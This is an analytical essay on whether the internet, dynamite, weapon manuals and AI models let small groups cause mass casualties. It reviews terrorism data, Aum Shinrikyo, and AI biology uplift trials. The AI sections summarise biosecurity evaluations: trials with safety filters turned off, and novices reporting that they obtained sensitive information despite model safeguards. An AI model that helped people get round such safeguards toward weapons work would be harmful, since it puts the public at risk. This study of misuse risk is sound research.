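The political scientist David Benson argued in *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism* (2014) that security services gain at least as much from the internet as terrorists do. Plotters can find instructions and talk to allies abroad, but they leave records that the police can search. Benson noted that internet access had spread around the world without a matching rise in completed transnational attacks.

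The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile mainly from news reports, allows a broader comparison. Its figures also cover domestic attacks and include attackers who died.

| Year | Deaths in terrorist attacks | Share of the world's people online |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4,400 | 7% |
| 2005 | 6,300 | 16% |
| 2010 | 7,800 | 29% |
| 2014 | 44,500 | Just under 40% |
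| 2019 | 20,300 | 54% |

Deaths from terrorism rose almost sixfold between 2010 and 2014, then fell by more than half while about a billion more people went online. Neither change shows what effect the internet had, so the rise does not refute Benson. About three-quarters of the deaths in 2014 were in Iraq, Nigeria, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Syria, which all had wars or insurgencies. In Afghanistan, fewer than one person in ten was online.

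The internet could also raise the number of recorded deaths without causing any. An attack in a remote village is more likely to enter the database if a local paper has a website, and the researchers adopted a more automated way of searching the news in 2012.

Benson's argument is also mainly about transnational attacks, and he published it just as Islamic State was becoming powerful. More than 40,000 foreigners travelled to join jihadist groups in Syria and Iraq, and many had watched Islamic State's propaganda online. Some would have gone without it, as foreign volunteers had gone to Afghanistan in the 1980s, but the number was unusually large.

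In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues examined 223 people who, up to 2014, had been convicted of terrorism in British courts or had died carrying out an attack. They found evidence that 61% had been active online in connection with their radicalisation or plans. Just over half had learned something relevant online. From 2012 onwards that share was 76%, though the number of offenders each year had not risen much. About a tenth had used the internet to overcome a specific obstacle in planning an attack.

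The internet mattered most for difficult attacks. People who planned to use a homemade bomb had 3.3 times the odds of having learned online, and those who planned to attack a government target had 4.5 times. But people who learned online were also much more likely to meet other extremists in person. Gill and colleagues conclude that the internet made radicalisation and planning easier but that neither depended on it.

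Their data could understate or overstate how much these offenders used the internet. They relied mostly on press reports and recorded a "no" when the reports didn't mention online activity, so they probably missed some. But only 14% of the convictions were for completed attacks, and British law makes it a crime to collect certain documents useful to terrorists, so some people were probably in the sample because of what they had downloaded. The data also don't show whether online weapons manuals let small groups kill more people, because most of these offenders never killed anyone.

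### Incitement in Myanmar and Germany

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacking villages of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate.

Few people in Myanmar were online before 2014, when the price of a phone connection fell sharply. Most of those who then went online used Facebook for nearly everything. The UN mission found that Facebook was useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company responded slowly and ineffectively. Military officers ran some of the accounts, often disguised as pages about celebrities or entertainment. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough.

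The mission did not say how many deaths Facebook caused, and it asked for an independent investigation of that question. Soldiers did much of the killing, on orders, and the army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and 1991, before the country had public internet. Facebook probably made the violence more popular and drew in more civilians, but it is much less likely that its absence would have stopped the army from attacking.

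Germany has better data. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in 4,466 municipalities between January 2015 and early 2017. Most were damage to refugee homes, but they included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. For each week, Müller and Schwarz counted the posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They also estimated what share of each town's people used that page. Their main equation was, in simplified form,

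attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD users per head × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect

The town effect removes permanent differences between towns, such as a long history of racism, and the week effect removes anything that affected the whole country equally. A positive β means that when anti-refugee posts increase nationally, attacks increase more in towns with more users of the page. Müller and Schwarz found this pattern, both with the original page and when they used Nutella's page to measure each town's Facebook use.

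Towns with many AfD users might react more strongly to the same news even without Facebook. So Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook had technical failures or a town lost its internet connection. A typical local outage eliminated the link between posts and attacks.

The outage test is clever but relies on little data. Towns averaged about one incident every three years. According to the paper's summary figures, severe local outages affected only about 300 of nearly 500,000 town-weeks. If outages had no effect, about two incidents would be expected in those weeks. Facebook's national outages affected every town at once, but there were only eight.

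A later German law provided another test. From January 2018, it threatened large social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they did not promptly remove hateful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller (2022) found that incidents then fell more in towns with more AfD followers, by about 0.8 percentage points for a town one standard deviation above the average. Before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in towns with many and few followers. Together the studies make it likely that social media caused some attacks in Germany, but the later one suggests the effect was small.

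### Disease alerts and a genome

The internet also helped doctors report epidemics that governments hid. ProMED, an email list that began in 1994, lets doctors and others report unusual outbreaks to readers around the world. Hitt's *Early inklings about SARS* describes how ProMED carried news of a strange pneumonia in southern China on 10 February 2003, a day before the Chinese health ministry told the World Health Organization about 305 cases. Officials had covered up the disease for weeks.

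On 30 December 2019 a ProMED editor who had seen Chinese social media reports posted a request for information about an undiagnosed pneumonia in Wuhan. The World Health Organization's office in China learned of the cases the next day. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020) reported a few days later that Wuhan police had summoned eight people for posting "false information" online. The internet sped up the warning by perhaps a day or two, but most governments then wasted several weeks.

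The virus's genome may have mattered more. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced it by 5 January 2020, but Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish. On 11 January his colleague Edward Holmes posted it on a public website, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Vaccine designers could work from the sequence without a sample of the virus. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled on a design within two days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain began vaccinating the public with another company's vaccine on 8 December, eleven months after the genome appeared.

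The internet was only part of the reason for that speed. Scientists also posted the SARS genome online in 2003, yet a vaccine took about 20 months to reach a human trial. Better vaccine technology, earlier research on related viruses and enormous public funding explain most of the difference. But without the internet, laboratories might have had to wait for a sample to arrive from China, which could easily have taken two weeks.

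The value of two weeks depends on how many lives the vaccines saved. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 million in the first year, or about 39,000 a day if spread evenly. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million by late 2024, or about 1,800 a day. Two weeks would therefore be worth roughly 25,000 to 550,000 lives.

The internet also helped people who opposed the vaccines. In an experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, false claims from social media reduced the share of people who definitely intended to get vaccinated by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. What people said they intended may not match what they did months later.

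### Software that updates itself

The internet's defences improved because it could deliver repairs as well as attacks. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed 26 days earlier, but most users hadn't installed the fix. A year later Microsoft released a version of Windows that switched on a firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. This protection came nearly 16 years after the Morris worm, even though programmers already understood the problem.

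Automatic repair takes little effort from users, but it can be expensive for companies. Microsoft's removal tool cleaned about 500,000 hijacked computers in Britain in the first half of 2010, mostly without their owners doing anything. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates of up to $1 million to develop one fix for important business software, and over $1 million in lost working time each time Google restarted its employees' computers to install one.

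The fall in worm damage after 2008 fits the spread of automatic updates, but updates do not fully explain it. SoBig and MyDoom spread because people opened email attachments, so better spam filters probably mattered too. Criminals also changed their methods, since stealing quietly pays better than releasing a worm that makes the news.

Automatic updates can also cause damage. NotPetya first reached Ukrainian companies through the update system of a popular accounting program. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

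### More disruption, but probably not more deaths

The timing of the internet's development favoured attackers. People could attack connected computers from the start, but ordinary users waited years for automatic protection. Disease alerts also came early, but they protected people from natural outbreaks rather than securing computers.

The internet probably gave attackers a cost advantage, because the spam figures show how much a cheap attack can force others to spend on defence. Richer defenders could afford this spending, and payment fraud fell as a share of payments. We don't know the balance between states because of secrecy. The internet's record would look much worse if a government used its hidden access to shut down power or water for weeks. It would look better if repeated victim surveys showed losses shrinking over many years relative to the online economy.

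Small groups can now disrupt far more than they could before 1988. A few criminals can close hospitals in another country, though such attacks have killed very few people. The British terrorism cases suggest that the internet made plots easier to prepare without greatly increasing their number.

The internet's effect on total deaths depends on how many deaths and how many saved lives are attributed to it. Terrorists killed about 145,000 people between 2014 and 2017. If the internet was responsible for a tenth of those deaths and, implausibly, for all 10,000 in Myanmar, the total would be about 24,500. That is roughly the low estimate of the lives saved by designing vaccines two weeks faster, and a small fraction of the high estimate.

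False claims about vaccines could change this result. Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere estimated that fuller vaccination would have prevented about 319,000 American deaths by April 2022. If online falsehoods caused one in ten of those deaths, the toll was about 32,000 in the United States alone, enough to put harm ahead on the low estimate but not on the high one. Better evidence on why people refused the vaccine would therefore do more to settle the question than another count of cyberattacks.

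## Whether wider knowledge lets small groups kill many people

States have done most of the deliberate killing described so far. Fear of retaliation often holds them back, but it may not stop a sect or a lone killer. According to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), this difference means that governments mostly have to deter other states from using biological weapons, but may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. Printing, chemistry and the internet all made information harder to cut off. If information were the main thing small groups lacked, they should have become much deadlier since Nobel patented dynamite in 1867.

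### Dynamite

Dynamite alarmed governments because one person could carry enough of it to wreck a building. In April 1883 the British Parliament responded to the threat by passing a new explosives law in little more than a day. Albert Parsons, an anarchist newspaper editor in Chicago, welcomed the power dynamite gave individuals. In 1886, shortly before he was sentenced to death, he told the court that dynamite made everybody equal because armies and police could not counter it.

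The attacks killed few people. Irish republicans bombed barracks, railway stations and Parliament between 1881 and 1885, but their campaign killed only a handful of people, including three bombers who blew themselves up at London Bridge. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimates that anarchists outside Russia killed roughly 160 people between 1880 and 1914, fewer than five a year, and they used knives and pistols as well as bombs.

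The toll was much higher in Russia, where the historian Anna Geifman estimates that revolutionaries killed or wounded about 17,000 people in the early twentieth century. But they belonged to a movement with thousands of members and wide public sympathy, so their record is weak evidence of what a few people can do alone.

Single bombs did become deadlier. In 1910 trade unionists dynamited the *Los Angeles Times* building and killed 21 people. A wagon full of dynamite killed 38 on Wall Street in 1920, and Communists who blew up a church in Sofia in 1925 killed at least 150. These attacks did not make small groups as powerful as governments. A bomb kills only the people near it and works only once, so killing more people takes more bombs and more bombers, and each new recruit might be a police informer. Armies and police also had dynamite, in much larger amounts.

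### Manuals for making weapons

The anarchist Johann Most took a job in an American explosives factory to learn the trade, and in 1885 published *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, an instruction manual. After somebody threw a bomb at police in Chicago's Haymarket Square, prosecutors used the book as evidence against Albert Parsons and seven other men, though they never established who threw the bomb.

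Ann Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* (2015) traces such manuals from Most's book through *The Anarchist Cookbook* (1971) to the internet. She worries at least as much about how courts used the manuals as about how readers did. Prosecutors have repeatedly treated owning one as a sign of violent intent, although many people bought them out of curiosity and much of the content came from publicly available army handbooks and engineering texts.

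Some readers of bomb-making manuals have used them in attacks. The two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had read instructions in an al-Qaeda online magazine. Gill and colleagues similarly found that in Britain, people who planned to use a homemade bomb were especially likely to have learned online. Manuals seem to help some people carry out small attacks, but there is little sign that they have helped anyone kill thousands.

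### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether a private group can make weapons of mass destruction, because it was so well funded and staffed. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, including science graduates, and more than a thousand lived in its compounds. Some estimates of its wealth reach $1 billion. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote the fullest study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security. The team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI, a foundation that works on nuclear and biological security.

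Aum began with biological weapons. From 1990 it repeatedly released what it believed were deadly germs or toxins in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In June 1994 the cult used a chemical weapon, sarin, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries in the subway attack, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. Many of the people counted as injured had only slight symptoms or none.

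At the launch of his report, Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Even the chemical programme cost the cult about $30 million by one common estimate, or well over $1 million for each person it killed. The Wall Street bombers, who used a horse and cart, had killed more people than both sarin attacks together.

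That is only partly reassuring, because Aum made the subway sarin in a hurry, expecting a police raid, and a more patient group might have killed far more people. The police had been slow to investigate a religious organisation, so the cult had years to learn from its mistakes. Danzig and his colleagues compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

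In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for the US Army for decades. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker learned his skills in a government programme, not from wider public knowledge.

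| Attack | Attackers | Means | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, 1920 | Unknown, probably anarchists | Dynamite | 38 |
| Air India Flight 182, 1985 | Sikh militants | Bomb in a suitcase | 329 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 14 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Two men | Truck bomb | 168 |
| American letters, 2001 | Probably one man | Anthrax | 5 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | 19 hijackers | Airliners | Nearly 3,000 |

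The attackers in the table who relied on the most advanced science killed the fewest people. The deadliest group used ordinary airliners as weapons after some members took flying lessons. Printing, chemistry and the internet did not give small groups anything like the bomb Bostrom imagines, made from metal, glass and a battery.

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum and the anthrax letters, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. More than twenty years later, this has not happened. But very few groups are known to have tried, and a handful of failures is not enough evidence that the next serious attempt would fail too.

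### What instructions leave out

The usual explanation for these failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the most detailed case for this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using the history of state programmes and interviews with scientists who had worked in them.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme was well funded and employed tens of thousands of people. But when managers moved production of a weapon from one site to another, the written instructions were not enough. The new site needed people who had already done the work, and then years of adjustment. Secrecy also kept scientists from discussing their problems with colleagues who might have solved them. Iraq spent years on a programme that produced only crude weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that good management and stable teams matter as much as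 equipment or published science. A terrorist cell in hiding would find it hard to provide good management or keep a stable team.

Her evidence is strong that states found it hard to build large stockpiles of dependable weapons that their armed forces could store and use on command. But a group that wanted only to start an epidemic would have a different and perhaps smaller task, so the obstacles it would face may be smaller than the Soviet difficulties suggest.

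Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and a whole written procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They argue that the barrier cannot be very high, because so many young people get past it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

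The distinction is useful, but most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest route to serious harm needs only the basic skills. Aum's record counts against that, though its biologists worked more than thirty years ago with much poorer tools and information.

### A bet on biological disaster

In 2002 Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal of Britain, bet $1,000 that biological terrorism or error would kill a million people by 2020, according to *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. In 2017 Pinker took the other side of a similar bet for $400. Under the terms given in the Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, "bioterror or bioerror" had to cause a million casualties in a single event, within six months starting no later than 31 December 2020.

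Covid-19 easily caused that many casualties in time, so who won depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or passed naturally from animals to people. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, argues in The Spectator that it escaped and that Rees has won. Others think an animal origin is more likely. American intelligence agencies have disagreed. In 2025 a World Health Organization expert group said the available evidence pointed towards animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. In 2021 UnHerd reported that the bet had expired without a settlement.

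Even a clear win for Rees would not show that small groups can kill a million people. His terms covered accidents as well as terrorism, and the laboratories that Ridley suspects belonged to a state and were studying viruses to prevent epidemics. A leak would be strong evidence that protective research can go badly wrong, but almost no evidence that a malicious amateur could cause similar harm on purpose.

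### AI and virology questions

AI models might supply some of the missing skill because, unlike a printed manual, they can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create, measures this ability with written questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

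In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 answered about 44% of the questions on a virology test correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, also reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

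People with little training can use this knowledge too, at least for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each used only one of the two. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

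Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. That comparison somewhat overstates the novices' ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

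### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test, and the largest trial of it so far found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in summer 2025, without help from other people. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

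The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered to the public. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and, from August, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Hong and colleagues had the companies' safety filters switched off, so those filters cannot explain the result.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
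| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row means very little, because the AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished. The difference in the second row narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the one in the third row met it. People with AI also learned to grow cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

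Hong and colleagues had planned for many more novices to finish than did, assuming 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' forecasts averaged 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, which were also too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

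### Was the missing ingredient skill or good advice?

At first the trial seemed to support the tacit-knowledge argument. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is learning manual skills. The people using AI also lost confidence in it as the weeks passed.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the hardest tasks. Participants could do the planning part of that task entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting the planning right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that about four-fifths had failed at the lab work.

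The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice what it had seemed. Many of the others had failed after the AI gave them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

This weakens the tacit-knowledge argument without refuting it. Nobody knows how many of the people with bad plans would have failed in the lab even with good ones. More than half of those with a workable plan failed, even though Hong and colleagues had simplified the task. And an AI's right answer in a replayed conversation does not show that it would help a real beginner finish the work.

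Automation could make users' manual skills less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Its users need less skill, but other people built the laboratory, keep it supplied and step in when equipment fails. AutoDNA has so far worked only with DNA and similar molecules, and its designers did not test whether a beginner could use it to do anything dangerous.

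### What developers report about their newest models

Every model in these trials is at least a year old. Anthropic alone has since released several generations, most recently the two models announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. No published trial has tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from the companies that make them.

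Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how much a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model passes the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out the first kind of help. It now treats its strongest models as past the first threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

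MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision, points out that the evidence depends heavily on human testers and may have involved fewer than ten experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the definition of the second threshold, which makes verdicts from different months harder to compare.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's newest results, from two exercises with 16 participants each. Between 80% and 90% of participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report on this model or its predecessors has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and at computation, but it overestimated how new its ideas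 were and misjudged which details mattered. Mowshowitz thinks this small improvement probably did not make the model dangerous, but he doubts that the same method would give warning before an improvement that did make a model dangerous.

OpenAI reports a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a test in which two leading pandemic experts tried to get new and dangerous ideas from the model with its safeguards off. They found it poor at combining known concepts into new threats. However, only two experts took part, and a group copying a known weapon would not need new ideas.

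The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but that how much such help raises the real risk remains very uncertain. A report by Anthropic (2026) on misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 includes biological cases. In one, according to WDBO, a user wanted help making a virus more harmful.

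### Amodei's argument and the sceptics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for concern in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He takes up Joy's fear that knowledge could enable mass destruction, and argues that the people able to cause it have rarely wanted to. Someone able to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training, which takes discipline and leads to a career worth keeping. People who want to kill at random tend to lack that discipline. Amodei fears that AI will remove this barrier by guiding almost anyone through the work step by step.

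Suppose, as an invented example, that in a country of 100 million adults, 100 want to cause a massacre and 10,000 have the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If skilled people were ten times less likely than others to want a massacre, it would be 0.001. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would be 100 in either case, a 10,000-fold increase in the first and a 100,000-fold increase in the second. The increase would therefore be larger the more the world has relied on the good character of its experts.

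Amodei accepts that most people would never do this and that an attack might not follow quickly. He expects the risk to build over years and across millions of users. He also wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial by Hong and colleagues, published three weeks later, is consistent with a doubling of success on a typical laboratory task but makes a tripling unlikely for models from summer 2025.

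Sceptics make several replies. Quartz remarked that Amodei was delivering his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital", since he runs one of the companies building the technology. That is a reason to want outside evidence, but it does not make him wrong, and Fortune notes that he has voiced the same worry for years. An article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, reports that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough. Others point to Aum, which failed to make a working biological weapon despite having money, graduates and years of freedom.

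The historical reply is the strongest of these, but it assumes that an attacker has to learn as Aum did, with nobody to consult. Amodei is more convincing about motive than about ability. The anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them, show that a skilled person can also be a killer, but such cases are rare enough to support his general point that few people have both the skill and the motive. The only large laboratory trial found that AI gave modest help at most, and the companies' later tests suggest improvement but don't show that a beginner could make a weapon.

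### What trial would settle the point?

A repeat of the 2025 trial with current models would help most, but it would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people finish without AI, as in 2025, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, or about 140 for a tripling. It should again use a harmless virus and turn off the models' safeguards. Participants should carry out the whole project, since the 2025 tasks were separate and partly simplified. The trial should also include people with biology degrees, because they start much closer to success and no public trial has yet tested them in this way.

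If a third or more of the AI group finished, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others, lack of laboratory skill would no longer be a dependable protection. If both groups of 430 finished at the same low rate, the trial would rule out anything more than about a 1.7-fold improvement, and the tacit-knowledge argument would hold for those models. An attacker with the skill would still need to obtain materials, despite companies' screening of orders for synthetic genes, and find a way to cause harm with the result. A finding that AI helps would probably remain true, because later models are unlikely to be less capable, but a finding of no large improvement would need checking again after each major release.

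## Whether protection can keep up when research speeds up

New models overtook those tested in the 2025 laboratory trial within months of its end, and protections could fall behind in the same way. Faster research helps people who design vaccines as well as people who design weapons, but protection also requires testing a vaccine on volunteers, building factories, persuading people to accept the injection and delivering it. These steps may not speed up when laboratory research does. If weapons need fewer slow steps than protections, faster research alone could favour harm.

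### A worked example

Suppose a weapon takes 10 years of research. Work on the protection starts at the same time and takes 12 years, and getting the protection to everyone takes another 3. People are safe after 15 years, so the protection lag is 5 years.

Now suppose research becomes ten times faster but roll-out does not. The weapon takes 1 year and the protection takes 1.2 years plus 3, so the lag falls to 4.2 − 1 = 3.2 years. People spend less time exposed to each weapon, but new weapons also arrive more often. At any moment,

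average number of weapons without protection = new weapons per year × lag in years

If a new weapon used to arrive every ten years and one now arrives every year, the average rises from 0.5 to 3.2.

| Research speed | Roll-out time | Lag | Average number without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Ten times faster | 3 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 |
| Ten times faster | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 |
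| Ten times faster | About 16 weeks | 0.5 years | 0.5 |

Halving the roll-out time helps, but still leaves more than three times as many weapons unanswered as before. To bring that number back to 0.5, roll-out has to become ten times faster too.

The example assumes that attackers can use a weapon as soon as the research ends. That is roughly true of an attack on software, but armies have to build missiles and aircraft. If the weapon also needs 3 years of manufacturing, the lag is 2 years at the normal pace and 0.2 years at the faster one, and the average number of weapons without protection stays at 0.2. So the argument applies mainly to weapons that need little manufacturing. It is also weaker where one protection works against many weapons, as clean indoor air does against many germs.

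In the original example, ten weapons arrive over a century at the old pace, and people are exposed to each for 5 years, for a total of 50 weapon-years. At the new pace, the same ten arrive within a decade and the total is 32 weapon-years. If each weapon-year carries the same risk, the faster pace lowers the total risk from the ten weapons, even though it makes any given year more dangerous.

### A century of progress in a decade

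MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that research is more likely than not to speed up tenfold once AI can replace human researchers, unless countries agree to slow down. To illustrate this, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

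If technology advanced ten times faster and people thought and acted ten times faster too, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human decisions and official timetables do not. They compare it to a century of normal progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

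In medicine, for example, the American regulator met to discuss Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that requires at least 15 days' public notice. A month is a small part of an eleven-month vaccine programme. If the other ten months shrank to one, the wait for the meeting would take up half the total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in mathematics and computer science and least in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. That is discouraging for vaccines, which depend on such experiments. Designing a germ also takes experiments, but an attacker has no reason to run safety trials or wait for a regulator.

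Because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a tenfold acceleration in research would take about 22 times the research effort, or about 80 times if laboratories and equipment do not grow as well. Sustaining that pace would take far more, because discoveries get harder to make. They use a 10,000-fold increase over ten years as a cautious requirement. They expect AI research effort to exceed this, growing at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

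How much research speeds up depends heavily on how well researchers can divide up the work. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling everything a factory uses at least doubles its output, whereas two research teams might make the same discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this difficulty. In one version of their model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises the pace of progress only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder, and they concede that the case is then no longer clear.

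Even a smaller acceleration could matter. In the weapons example, research three times faster would raise the average number of weapons without protection from 0.5 to 1.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare now for faster progress, but they do not claim that it would be worse overall.

### Could going faster be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it often would be. They study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and

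chance of survival = e^(−sum of all the yearly risks)

Suppose humanity must get through 50 years with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. Its chance of surviving is about 95%. If technology advances twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance of surviving rises to about 97.5%. Stopping would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would then continue for ever. If the risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances.

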